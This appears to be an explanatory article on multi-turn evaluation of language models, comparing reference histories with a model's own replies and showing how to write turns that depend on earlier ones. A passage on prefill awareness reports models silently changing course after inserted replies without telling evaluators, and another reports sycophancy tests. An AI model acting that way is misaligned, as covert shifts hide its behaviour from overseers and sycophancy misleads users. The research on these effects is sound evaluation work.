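# Multi-turn evaluation on a model's own earlier replies: testing state tracking and dependence between turns

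## How a conversation is rolled forward, and what a single-turn test cannot show

Multi-turn evaluation tests a language model over a conversation of several messages rather than a single question and answer. People often use chat assistants this way, asking for a draft, objecting to part of it, adding a requirement they forgot, or changing their minds. In one family of multi-turn tests, called rolled-forward evaluations, the evaluator leaves the model's own replies in the conversation and adds the next request after them, so the model has to work with whatever it wrote before. Unlike isolated prompts, these tests can measure whether a model keeps to the instructions that still hold, whether it drops the ones the user has withdrawn, and whether a later change damages work that was right.

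### What the model receives at each turn

A chat model keeps nothing from one message to the next, so the program that runs the conversation resends all of it each time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that each request carries the full history. OpenAI also describes its text-generation requests as stateless, and tells developers to append the model's previous output to the next input. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers (at Anthropic this is a beta feature) so that developers don't have to resend it. The earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for all of it again at every turn.

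A model processes a conversation as one long string of tokens, or word fragments. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a page of documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a template joins the messages together, with markers to show which are the user's and which are the assistant's. The model then continues the string from a marker that opens a new assistant turn. By the third user message, the model's first two replies are part of its input, and it cannot edit them. Anthropic's guide also allows developers to supply synthetic assistant messages in place of the model's own replies, and some evaluators make heavy use of this.

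Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the model's reply. The loop runs as follows.

1. The evaluator sends $u_1$, and the model writes $a_1$.
2. The evaluator adds $a_1$ to the history and puts $u_2$ after it.
3. The model receives the whole history, $(u_1, a_1, u_2)$, and writes $a_2$.
4. The evaluator repeats steps 2 and 3 until the last turn, and scores some or all of the replies.

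In general, with $h_t$ for the history at turn $t$,

$$a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad h_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, a_t, u_{t+1}).$$

The tilde means that the model samples its reply from a probability distribution. Two runs of the same model on the same user messages can therefore produce different first replies, after which their histories differ for the rest of the conversation.

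Step 2 can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Anthropic tells developers to add the reply's content unchanged. For models that reason before they answer, OpenAI advises sending back every output item, including the encrypted reasoning, so an evaluator who appends only the visible text may be testing a different set-up from the one users meet. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text. Once a conversation exceeds that limit, some of it must be left out, and the "full" history is only the part that fits.

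### Three ways to fill the history

Suppose the first user message asks for an email that tells tenants the water will be off on Tuesday morning and gives a phone number to call. The second message asks the model to shorten the second paragraph. An evaluator can run these two turns in three ways.

| Design | Earlier assistant turns | User turns | What happens at turn two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference history | A person or another model wrote them in advance | Fixed | Every model shortens the same paragraph of the same email |
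| Self-generated history, scripted user turns | The tested model's own | Fixed | Each model shortens the second paragraph of its own email |
| Self-generated history, simulated user | The tested model's own | A language model writes them during the run | The simulated user reacts to the email it got, and may ask for something else |

With a reference history, the evaluator knows the exact context the model receives and can prepare a reference answer. *TurnWise* (2026) has a strong model write the intermediate assistant turns for this reason, so that only the final reply is tested. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that take in sound and images as well as text, includes a "teacher forcing" variant that replaces all of the model's earlier replies with correct answers. In the notation above, a reference reply $r_i$ replaces each earlier $a_i$. However, the evaluator cannot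 see how the model handles its own email.

Keeping the model's own replies in the history, with scripted user turns, restores that view, but the script may not fit those replies. For example, a model that wrote its email as a single paragraph is still asked to shorten the second paragraph. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which takes its questions from real patients, uses both designs. Its main run sends each patient's questions in order and keeps the model's own answers in the history. A second run, on 238 of the conversations, replaces those answers with physicians' answers and changes nothing else.

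A simulated user can avoid the misfit because it reads each reply before writing. The next user message depends on the conversation so far and on a scenario $s$ that the tested model does not see: $u_{t+1} \sim q(\,\cdot \mid h_t, a_t, s)$. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits this job into three steps. One call to a language model identifies what the tested model has just done. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake, supplying a missing fact or pointing out a contradiction. A second call writes that move as a message. The paper reports that when a language model improvised the user's messages from the scenario, it often ended the task too early or let side issues displace the final test.

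The usual starting point for multi-turn evaluation of chat assistants is MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and then for a rewrite of that post in which every sentence starts with the letter A, so the second turn depends on the model's first answer. Another defines $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, and then for the $x$ at which $f(x) = 0$. In principle, the model needs only the user's first message to answer this follow-up. But $f(2)$ is zero, so a model that got the first part right has already written down the answer to the second, while a model that got it wrong has a misleading result in its history.

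The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), gave average scores out of ten for each turn. GPT-4 rose from 8.96 on the first turn to 9.03 on the second. Every other model in the comparison scored lower on the second turn; Vicuna-7B, a small open model, fell from 6.69 to 5.30. These models are long out of date, and the lower scores could be due to harder questions, trouble with the earlier reply, or both.

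*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the main survey of the field, distinguishes static evaluation, where the benchmark supplies a fixed set of histories and targets, from interactive evaluation, where the model's reply affects the next input. It mostly classifies the MT-Bench family as static. That is right about the user's messages, which never change, but wrong about the history, which includes the model's own first answer when the second question arrives. By the survey's own definition, the retained history is part of the input at each turn. Evaluation with scripted user turns and self-generated history therefore falls between the two categories.

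### What a single prompt leaves out

*Beyond the Final Prompt* (Tannenbaum, 2026) measures how much a model's answer changes when it receives only the last message of a conversation. The study used 180 recorded conversations, some from commercial data and some from PRISM, a public dataset. A model answered each final message once with the whole conversation and once without it. A second model judged whether the two answers differed enough to change what the user would do, for instance by recommending a different item or breaking a stated constraint. After weighting, they did in 44.7% of cases (95% interval 33.8% to 56.1%). Adding a summary of the earlier turns, of at most 160 words, reduced this to 30.8%. These figures probably overstate the effect, because two answers to the same full conversation would also differ some of the time. Tannenbaum drew only one answer per condition, so there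 was no such pair to compare against.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify user messages from real chat logs and found that 36.4% of the later ones were self-contained, meaning they needed no conversation history. A benchmark can therefore have many turns and still test little that a list of separate prompts would not.

The difference comes from cross-turn dependency, which a turn has when it cannot be answered correctly without something from an earlier turn. "Shorten the second paragraph" depends on the model's earlier reply, while a request to answer in French from now on makes later turns depend only on the user's words. Huang and colleagues give examples of both kinds. In one, the user asked for references and then complained that the second one was not working, which makes no sense without the assistant's list.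 In another, the user's feedback on a storage design was so concrete that a model could start afresh from the user's messages alone.

In *MT-Eval*, Kwan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tried to turn their 1,170 conversation turns into single prompts. For most kinds of turn, they could put the relevant document and instructions into one message. They built no single-turn version of follow-up questions about the model's last answer, because each model had given a different answer. An evaluator could paste each model's own answer into a fresh prompt, but this would still be a rolled-forward test in a different format.

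The current state is all the facts, instructions and document contents that should hold at a given turn, after all additions, replacements and withdrawals. In the email example, the state after the second turn consists of the new, shorter paragraph, the other paragraphs unchanged, the Tuesday date and the phone number. A single prompt supplies the whole state, so the model never has to assemble it from earlier turns. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability directly, using conversations that run to 50 turns and in which the user adds and replaces instructions. A reply succeeds only if it satisfies every instruction active at that turn.

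Models can fail in conversation at tasks they could solve from a single prompt, because they have to assemble the state across turns. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that a model had consistently failed over several turns and put all of the user's facts, constraints and the final question into one prompt. A substantial share of the failures became passes, and most of the scenarios the model had passed before still passed.

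If the user then adds a third message saying the water will be off on Wednesday instead, this replacement makes "Tuesday" stale. The word still appears in the user's first message and very likely in both of the model's drafts, against a single mention of Wednesday. An evaluator could write one prompt that names both days and says which is right, but the model would then only have to read a correction, with no earlier drafts of its own that say Tuesday. In one version of SEQUOR, the user replaces the instruction every ten turns, so by the first replacement the history holds ten replies that the model wrote under the old instruction. Huang and colleagues describe a real case in which a user had received clustering code based on one method, UMAP, and later asked for another, t-SNE. The model carried a distance setting over from the old code, where it belonged, into the new code, where it was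 a bug. With its previous reply removed from the history, the model wrote the new code correctly.

A regression is the loss, at a later turn, of something the model got right earlier. The model regresses if it shortens the email's second paragraph as asked but drops the phone number that the first message required. A single reply cannot show this, because there is no earlier reply to compare it with. Even a multi-turn test misses it if the evaluator scores each reply only against the latest request. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes such scoring as the usual practice in code benchmarks. In its test conversations, each request instead builds on the code so far. The second message asks for a check that rejects invalid input, the third for support for numbers written as text, and the fourth for caching, which must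 leave both earlier additions in place. The researchers rerun the original tests after every turn.

### Why this is not long-context retrieval

Tests of long-context retrieval also put a lot of text before the question, but the evaluator supplies that text, it is the same for every model, and it contains the right answer. In a rolled-forward evaluation, the model wrote much of the text itself. Some of it may be wrong, and some was right when the model wrote it but no longer is. The model can easily find the word "Tuesday" in the history, but that is now the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that long-context benchmarks can test whether a model finds a fact or a constraint, but not how it handles constraints that drift, conflict or give way to later ones.

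Models can do worse in conversation even when the input is not long. The prompts in MT-Eval averaged about 760 words, yet most of the 11 models that Kwan and colleagues tested in 2024 scored lower in conversation than on single-prompt versions of the same tasks. In very long conversations, the effects of length and of multiple turns are mixed together. When a SEQUOR conversation outgrew a model's context limit, Canaverde and colleagues kept a sliding window of the history, so an instruction from the first turn could have dropped out of the input. A failure at turn 50 in such a run would therefore be weak evidence about how the model handles its own earlier replies.

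Keeping the model's replies in the history causes two problems. First, a mistake in $a_1$ becomes part of the input to every later turn, so it can lower the model's score on several turns, and it may also make new mistakes more likely. Second, each model writes its own $a_1$, so two models that receive identical user messages are tested on different inputs from the second turn on.

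## Choosing whose replies fill the history

A reference history keeps a model's early mistakes out of later turns and gives every model the same test, but it leaves out the situations that the model's own replies would create. Several well-known multi-turn benchmarks use reference histories, so their scores don't measure the same thing as scores from conversations that continue from the model's own replies.

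### What a fixed past makes easier

With a reference history, a later turn doesn't depend on what the tested model wrote earlier. In the email to tenants, a model that left out the phone number at turn one would still be given an email that includes it at turn two. The evaluator can therefore score each turn as a separate item and run the turns in any order. To test only the tenth turn, the evaluator needs one reply from the model instead of ten.

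Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built 1,388 dialogues with 4,208 turns for *MT-Bench-101*. GPT-4 wrote both sides of every dialogue, with a separate prompt for each of 13 tasks. Five annotators then screened the dialogues and kept only those that all five rated highly. The tested model answers the user's message at each turn, and GPT-4 scores the answer from 1 to 10. The next turn follows GPT-4's original reply, so the tested model's answer never enters the history. Bai, Liu and colleagues use the lowest turn score as the score for the whole dialogue, on the grounds that one bad reply can spoil a conversation.

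Bai and colleagues cite fairness and coherence as reasons for this design. Coherence matters most when the assistant is supposed to lead the conversation. In one task, the user asks for something vague, the assistant asks what they mean, and the user explains. The user's explanation is scripted, so it would make little sense if the tested model had asked a different question or none. Keeping GPT-4's question in the history ensures that the explanation fits.

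A reference history can also put every model in a situation it would seldom reach on its own. In the self-correction task of MT-Bench-101, the assistant's earlier reply contains an error and the user points it out. In the self-affirmation task, the earlier reply is right and the user wrongly objects. A strong model would rarely make the error in the first task, so an evaluator who used the model's own replies would have few cases to score.

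Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, fix the whole conversation up to the last user message, and the tested model writes a single reply. The benchmark has 273 conversations of up to ten turns, in four categories:

- Instruction retention: the model must still follow an instruction that the user gave in the first turn for the whole conversation.
- Inference memory: the model must use an earlier detail without a reminder. For example, a user mentions their girlfriend's nut allergy while choosing a restaurant and later asks for dessert recipes.
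- Reliable versioned editing: the model must revise a document over several rounds, including going back to the right earlier draft.
- Self-coherence: the model must stand by what the assistant said earlier when the user contradicts it.

The authorship of these conversations is more complicated than in MT-Bench-101. One language model planned each conversation, a second played a user who tried to provoke a failure, and one of six models from 2024, picked at random, wrote the assistant's turns. Human annotators then edited the text, changing about a quarter of it on average. They kept only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed, which, as the researchers acknowledge, biases the benchmark against those six. (The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 41.4%.)

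Fixed replies weaken the self-coherence category most. In one of its conversations, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader, including a step for registering the device once it is on Wi-Fi. The user later says that the device is connected, so all that remains is to choose a book, and most of the models agreed. The category is meant to catch models that abandon their own statements to please the user, but the tested model usually didn't make the original statement. A model that agrees may be trying to please the user, or it may never have considered registration necessary.

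A fixed conversation also lets the evaluator add difficulty without changing the answer. For the Chinese benchmark *Hy-MultiTurn*, Ye, Tao and colleagues (2026) identified six kinds of failure in real chatbot logs but rewrote or synthesized all 209 test dialogues, because raw logs are hard to reproduce and mix several causes of failure. They settled the correct answer and the scoring first, then inserted irrelevant turns, from 5 to more than 40, and checked that none of them changed or revealed the answer. An evaluator can't check this fully in advance if the tested model writes the assistant's turns, because its reply to an irrelevant message might repeat the fact it is supposed to remember.

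### Correct replies double as worked examples

Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, which is called in-context learning. A history full of correct replies supplies such examples, so a model can appear to improve during a conversation.

Bai and colleagues saw average scores rise from turn to turn in three of their 13 tasks and called the improvement illusory. They checked this with one small model, ChatGLM3-6B, on two of the tasks. Its scores rose over the conversation when the history contained GPT-4's replies, but gradually fell when it contained the model's own. Scoring a dialogue by its lowest-scoring turn stops easy later turns from raising the score, but if that turn comes late, GPT-4's earlier replies may still have helped the model on it.

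*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar warning about function calling, in which a model operates outside software by writing commands for it. Human annotators wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns in 109 conversations. The researchers cut the conversations at each point where the assistant makes a call, which gave 506 test items, each with the correct history up to that point. They preferred this to simulating the user, because the simulated user's errors can hide how well the model did. They also preferred it to combining scripted user turns with the model's own replies, because that method penalizes a model for taking a different route to the same goal.

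In Alkhouli and colleagues' results, Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations. They suggest this may be an artifact, because a longer history contains more correct calls for the model to imitate. They didn't test this explanation, and the group of longest conversations had only 25 examples.

In 2024, Kwan and colleagues compared the two kinds of history by running five models on three MT-Eval tasks, once with each model's own replies and once with GPT-4 replies that people had checked. The table gives the scores out of ten for two of the tasks. Recollection tests whether a model keeps to something the user set at the start. In Refinement, the user adds one constraint after another.

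| Model | Recollection, own replies | Recollection, reference replies | Refinement, own replies | Refinement, reference replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.71 | 9.89 | 7.85 | 7.86 |
| Vicuna-13B | 4.64 | 7.32 | 6.37 | 7.15 |
| Qwen-14B | 4.43 | 7.00 | 6.11 | 6.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 7.29 | 6.58 | 7.38 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.21 | 7.11 | 6.77 | 7.17 |

On Recollection, the four open models are about two points apart with their own replies and only 0.32 apart with reference replies. Mixtral ranks last of the four with its own replies but third with reference replies. The models clearly weren't equally good at keeping to an early instruction in their own conversations, but a reader of the reference scores alone would conclude that they were about equal. In the third task, Expansion, each turn sets a different exercise on the same document, and reference replies added at most 0.17 points.

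Kwan and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains: the reference replies keep early errors out of the history, and they serve as examples. They take GPT-4's tiny gain as support for the first explanation, since GPT-4 makes few errors. But GPT-4 also wrote the reference replies, so its histories with and without them were probably very similar.

Another of their experiments supports both explanations. The models classified documents after seeing four or nine earlier labeled ones. Compared with no history, correct labels raised accuracy by 0 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model, and random labels lowered it by 4 to 31. Vicuna-13B scored 75% with no history, 81% after correct labels and 45% after random ones. Correct labels helped about as much when none of the earlier documents belonged to the same class as the new one, so the models weren't just copying the answer. All five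 models are old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

### How models treat replies they did not write

An evaluator who supplies the assistant's turns assumes the model will continue from them as if it had written them. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier output. They collected 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether indie games are better than blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text presented as the model's own, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier content had come from someone else.

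When the inserted text argued against its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and it never denied writing text that was its own. It reported the insertion least often when the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply, which is what a reference history consists of. In a further 28% of those cases, Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference without saying that it hadn't written the reply.

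Models went back mainly because of the content of the inserted text. All eight models in this experiment went back far more often when the text opposed their preference than when it agreed, and rewriting the text in another model's style made almost no difference. This suggests that a reference reply can affect the next answer just by taking an approach the tested model would not have taken, whether or not the model detects anything unusual.

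In a second experiment, closer to an ordinary benchmark, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and asked 14 models to rate how likely it was that the turn came from elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it would give a replaced turn a higher rating than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66, and GPT-4o and two smaller GPT models did worse than guessing. The tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so they had to spot the turn that didn't match the others. A reference history by a single author would offer fewer clues.

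When Wang and colleagues only asked the models to continue these conversations, every model mentioned tampering less than 1% of the time. Benchmarks don't normally include questions about who wrote the history, so open objections should rarely disrupt them. The 28% figure is more worrying, because a model that changes course without saying so leaves no sign of it in the transcript for the evaluator.

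Formatting can also reveal that a model didn't write the earlier replies in a transcript. The evaluation software had added hidden metadata tags to saved GPT-5.2 messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written those messages. The tags weren't visible in the software's transcript viewer, so evaluators who reuse saved conversations need to inspect the raw request sent to the model.

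Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a difference that shows up without any question about authorship. Five chat models with 27 to 72 billion parameters answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all five sets of answers. The researchers measured the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to $v$ as the next token. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. Across models of different sizes, the effect was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, and it was missing from a base model that had not yet had chat training.

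When asked, Llama-3.1-70B could also report that the beginning of its answer had been inserted. On five test topics it gave that verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99, although the researchers had picked those topics because detection worked reliably on them. They conclude that a model's behavior after inserted text differs from its natural behavior, which complicates the use of such text in evaluation. They used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier. They also measured certainty rather than correctness, so an evaluator can't infer from the results whether a reference history would raise or lower a score.

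### What each design estimates

Let $S_t(h)$ be the probability that a model answers turn $t$ correctly when its history is $h$. With a reference history $h_t^{\text{ref}}$, the evaluator estimates

$$R_t = S_t(h_t^{\text{ref}}),$$

which is the model's accuracy after one particular past, normally a correct one. With self-generated histories, the evaluator estimates the average over the pasts that the model usually produces:

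$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \text{model}}\left[S_t(h_t)\right] = c_t\,S_t^{\text{right}} + (1 - c_t)\,S_t^{\text{wrong}}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the probability that all of the model's earlier replies were correct, and the two $S$ terms are its average accuracy when those replies were all correct and when at least one was wrong. For example, a hypothetical model might get turn one right 80% of the time, and turn two right 90% of the time after a correct first reply but 50% of the time after a wrong one. Its score at turn two with a self-generated history is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$. With a reference history it would score about 0.90, if a correct reply written by someone else has the same effect on the model as a correct reply of its own.

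That condition is doubtful. Reference replies may be better examples than the model's own correct replies, which would raise $R_t$ above 0.90, or they may take an approach the model wouldn't choose, which could raise or lower it. The difference $R_t - G_t$ therefore doesn't measure only the damage from early mistakes. Separating the causes requires replay experiments such as those in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), which change the assistant's turns in finished conversations and keep the user's messages.

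Evaluators can also use reference histories to estimate the chance that a model gets every turn right. In the example this is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, where each factor is the model's accuracy on a turn when all earlier turns, if any, are correct. Alkhouli and colleagues score sequences of function calls this way. The estimate works well for function calls because there is often only one right call, so the reference history is the same as the model's own correct history. It is rougher for emails, because two good emails can differ in almost every sentence. The estimate doesn't measure how well the model does after a mistake in either case.

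Anthropic uses both designs to test its Claude models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one test, another Claude model acts out a scenario with the tested model over dozens of exchanges, and a third model grades the conversation. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70% to 85% lower than the older Opus 4.1, where lower is better. In the other test, the new models continue real conversations that older Claude models began. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%.

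So Opus 4.5 seldom becomes sycophantic in its own conversations, but it rarely changes direction in one that an older model started. Anthropic's explanation is that it trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, sometimes to a degree users may find excessive. The 10% is probably too harsh a measure, because Anthropic didn't select conversations in which the older model had behaved badly, and some may have needed no correction. Anthropic ran a similar test on conversations about suicide and self-harm, which older models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them and Opus 4.1 in 36%. Anthropic notes that this measures how well Claude recovers, not how well it would have handled the conversation from the start.

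### Matching the design to the question

| Question | History to use |
|---|---|
| Can the model handle this turn if everything before it was right? | Reference, with correct replies |
| Which of several models is best at one narrow skill, such as recalling an allergy? | Reference, the same for all |
| Can the model recover from a particular mistake? | Reference, with the mistake written in |
| How often will users get a correct answer at turn ten? | Self-generated |
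| Does the model stand by its own earlier statements, or revise its own drafts without damage? | Self-generated |
| Does the model get worse as its conversations go on? | Self-generated, with a reference run for comparison |
| How much does a model's score depend on who wrote the earlier replies? | Both, with the same user turns |

An evaluator who runs both designs on the same user turns can interpret a low score much better. If a model fails a turn in both, it probably can't do what the turn asks. If it fails only with its own replies, as Mixtral often did on Recollection, the cause is either those earlier replies or the lack of good examples. A model that fails only with the reference history may be reacting to an approach it wouldn't have taken, or the reference replies may be faulty.

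The reference replies should come from a source that isn't among the tested models. Otherwise one model gets a history in its own style, as GPT-4 did in MT-Eval. Using reference replies adds little work. Scoring every turn of a ten-turn conversation takes ten replies from the tested model whether the history contains reference replies or the model's own, and with reference replies the evaluator can request all ten at once.

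## Writing turns that depend on earlier ones

Huang and colleagues estimate that 36.4% of real follow-up messages are self-contained, so an evaluator has to build dependencies into the script. A shared topic isn't enough, and in their survey Li and colleagues don't count independent prompts on the same topic as multi-turn interaction.

### Kinds of dependency

The table continues the example of the email telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday.

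| Kind | User's message | What a correct reply needs | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following up | "Translate it into Spanish." | The latest version of the email | Translating an older draft |
| Refining | "Shorter than that, please." | The latest version and the original request | Cutting the phone number |
| Recalling from far back | Ten turns later, for a parking notice: "Use the same phone number as for the water." | A detail from the first turn | Making up a number |
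| Replacing | "It's Wednesday now, not Tuesday." | The new day everywhere in the email | Changing the subject line but not the text |
| Reverting | "Go back to the day we had first." | Tuesday | Keeping Wednesday |
| Withdrawing | "Leave out the phone number after all." | The email without the number | Keeping the number |
| Combining | "List every date the tenants need this month." | The current dates from several emails | Including a stale date |

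*StructFlowBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts the links between turns in real chat logs into six structures. In a follow-up, the user builds on the previous turn. In a refinement, the user changes or clarifies their previous message, and in a recall they return to something at least two turns back. An expansion introduces a theme and explores its subtopics over several turns, while a summary combines content from several turns. The sixth structure, unrelatedness, means a message has no link to the previous turn.

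The benchmark's 155 dialogues use reference histories in which GPT-4o wrote both sides. Each of the 13 models scored lowest on refinement. The best, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.80 on refinement and 0.99 on follow-ups. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap may have changed.

The six structures describe how turns connect, but not what happens to the facts in them. "It's Wednesday now" and "leave out the phone number" are both refinements if they come right after the email and recalls if they come later. Each turn also gets only one label, even if it draws on two earlier turns in different ways. To find out whether models drop stale content, an evaluator also needs to record whether each turn adds, replaces, restores or withdraws something.

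Hy-MultiTurn, the Chinese benchmark by Ye and colleagues, has tasks built around such changes. In one, a user works out the prices of a software product over 38 turns. The monthly fee for the basic plan drops from 99 to 79, rises to 129 and returns to 99. The annual discount factor goes from 0.8 to 0.75, back to 0.8 and finally to 0.85. The user also suggests two other pricing schemes and drops both. The last message asks for the final prices. The annual price is twelve monthly fees times the discount factor, so the right answer is $99 \times 12 \times 0.85 = 1009.80$. A model that missed the return to 99 would get 1,315.80, and one that used the old factor of 0.8 would get 950.40.

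The tested model writes its own replies in this task, as it does in four of the benchmark's six categories, while the other two use reference histories. Scores on the tasks with revised values ranged from 19.6% to 90.0% across 22 model configurations from mid-2026, the widest spread of any category. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked fifth overall but scored only 53.8% on these tasks. Ye and colleagues attribute the low score to stale values in its earlier replies.

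The researchers have some evidence that this is a general problem. For 17 of the configurations, they reran the tasks with different assistant turns. The average score was 61.3% with the model's own replies, 75.4% with replies by GPT-5.5, and 75.1% with no assistant text. Removing the replies helped about as much as supplying better ones, so the models' own text probably lowered their scores. However, the researchers ran each condition only once and used a single judge model. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same in all three conditions.

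MultiChallenge's versioned-editing tasks also include reversion, but the model has to restore a whole draft rather than a number. In both cases, the user's message has to identify one earlier version. After three price changes, for example, the user should say "go back to the price we started with" rather than "go back to the old price," which could mean more than one price.

Recall has a similar problem. In a Hy-MultiTurn task with a reference history, the user sets a rule for refund tickets, discusses other tickets for a dozen turns, and then asks, "Does it still go that way?" In the answer key, "it" means the refund tickets, although the user has just been talking about another kind. Many people would ask which ticket the user meant, so a model that asks has arguably given the better reply. An evaluator can avoid this by checking that several people who have read the whole conversation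 agree on what the message refers to.

A user can withdraw something that was in force, or suggest a change and then decide against it. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares accepted and rejected changes on 414 tasks, with the model's own replies in the history. In the paper's illustration, a user who wants four bags suggests buying two instead. The total falls from $300 to $150 if the user goes ahead, and stays at $300 if not.

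Average accuracy across eight models was 55.4% without any interruption, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. It was 51.0% when the user only asked two clarifying questions, so more than half of the drop after a rejection could be due to the extra turns. But the rejected values also seem to have caused some of the errors. Among tasks that a model solved without the interruption but failed after a rejection, about 60% of the final answers contained the rejected value.

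Combining several turns requires the most care, because one of them may give away the answer. *EgoOmniWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on first-person video, requires the final turn to draw on earlier facts and new footage, and excludes questions that a model could answer from the earlier text answers alone. The order of the turns also matters. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) splits questions that need several facts into separate messages. Some of these use phrases such as "that person", so each clue has to come after the one it refers to. The language model that split the questions sometimes invented people or packed two clues into one message, so the researchers reviewed every script by hand and discarded turns that added no information.

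### When the old answer is still right

A turn can depend on the history and still be too easy, if the model can pass by repeating what it said before. Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When History Helps and Hurts*, measured how much this matters in conversations about video and sound clips. The models wrote their own replies throughout. The researchers distinguish four relations between the user's request and the history:

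- Reconfirm: the user asks an earlier question about a new clip, and the answer is the same as before.
- Reground: the user asks an earlier question about a new clip, and the answer is different.
- Retrieve: the user asks a new question about an earlier clip, and the current clip doesn't suggest a strong rival answer.
- Rebind: the user asks a new question about an earlier clip, and the current clip suggests a plausible wrong answer.

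Across 13 models, median accuracy on open-ended questions was 93.7% when the model received the question and the right clip directly, and 72.3% in conversation. In five-turn conversations, the medians were 79.5% for Reconfirm and 48.5% for Reground, and 78.9% for Retrieve and 19.9% for Rebind. Each Reconfirm task is paired with a Reground task that has the same question, target clip and correct answer, and Retrieve and Rebind tasks are paired the same way, so the gaps within pairs come from the rest of the history. The exact size of the gaps is less certain, because language models did all the checking and scoring. With another judge and a simpler rubric, Qwen3-Omni's overall loss in conversation fell from 17.3 to 10.8 points.

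If the user changes the delivery day but the price is the same on both days, asking about the price won't show whether the model noticed the change. Each replacement in a script should change the answer that the evaluator scores.

A turn that asks "What did I say about the day?" tests whether the model can find an earlier instruction, but could miss a failure to apply it. Qwen3-Omni could state the earlier question in 96.8% of Reground cases but answered only 81.8% of them correctly. When the user repeated the question in the final message, accuracy rose to 95.2%.

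### A worked example: the menu

An evaluator could use this script to test replacement and reversion together. The model chooses three dishes, and the user then changes the plan. The prices come from one possible first reply.

| Turn | What the user does | Guests | Prices per head | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for three numbered dishes for 40 guests, each with a different price per head | 40 | 4, 6, 5 | 600 |
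| 2 | Raises the number of guests to 60 | 60 | 4, 6, 5 | 900 |
| 3 | Replaces dish 2 with one at half its price | 60 | 4, 3, 5 | 720 |
| 4 | Asks how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth | 60 | 4, 3, 5 | 720 |
| 5 | Returns to the original number of guests and asks for the total | 40 | 4, 3, 5 | 480 |

Each wrong total shows which update the model missed. A total of 720 means it missed the reversion and still used 60 guests. A total of 600 means it used the right number of guests but missed the replacement of the old dish. A total of 900 means it missed both updates. All three totals were correct earlier in the conversation, but 480 was not, so a model can't pass by copying an earlier total.

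Another possible cause of the answer of 600 is that the model took the return to the original number of guests as a return to the whole original plan. If its reply at turn 3 included the cheaper dish, the model made the replacement and later dropped it, which is a regression.

The user makes the reversion and asks for the total in the same message because, in separate turns, many models would give the new total before being asked. The final question would then only test whether they could repeat it.

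Suppose another model chooses dishes at 3, 8 and 4 per head. Its first total is also 600, but its correct final total is $40 \times (3 + 4 + 4) = 440$. A third model might choose 8, 10 and 7, and its correct final total would be 800. A fixed answer key of 480 would mark both correct answers wrong. The evaluator knows the guest numbers and the changes in advance, but the prices exist only in the transcript, so the program has to compute the key from each model's first reply.

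Write $p_1, p_2, p_3$ for the prices in that reply, $g_1 = 40$ for the original number of guests and $g_2 = 60$ for the higher one. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{correct} &= g_1\left(p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2 + p_3\right), & \text{missed reversion} &= g_2\left(p_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2 + p_3\right),\\
\text{missed replacement} &= g_1\left(p_1 + p_2 + p_3\right), & \text{missed both} &= g_2\left(p_1 + p_2 + p_3\right).
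\end{aligned}
$$

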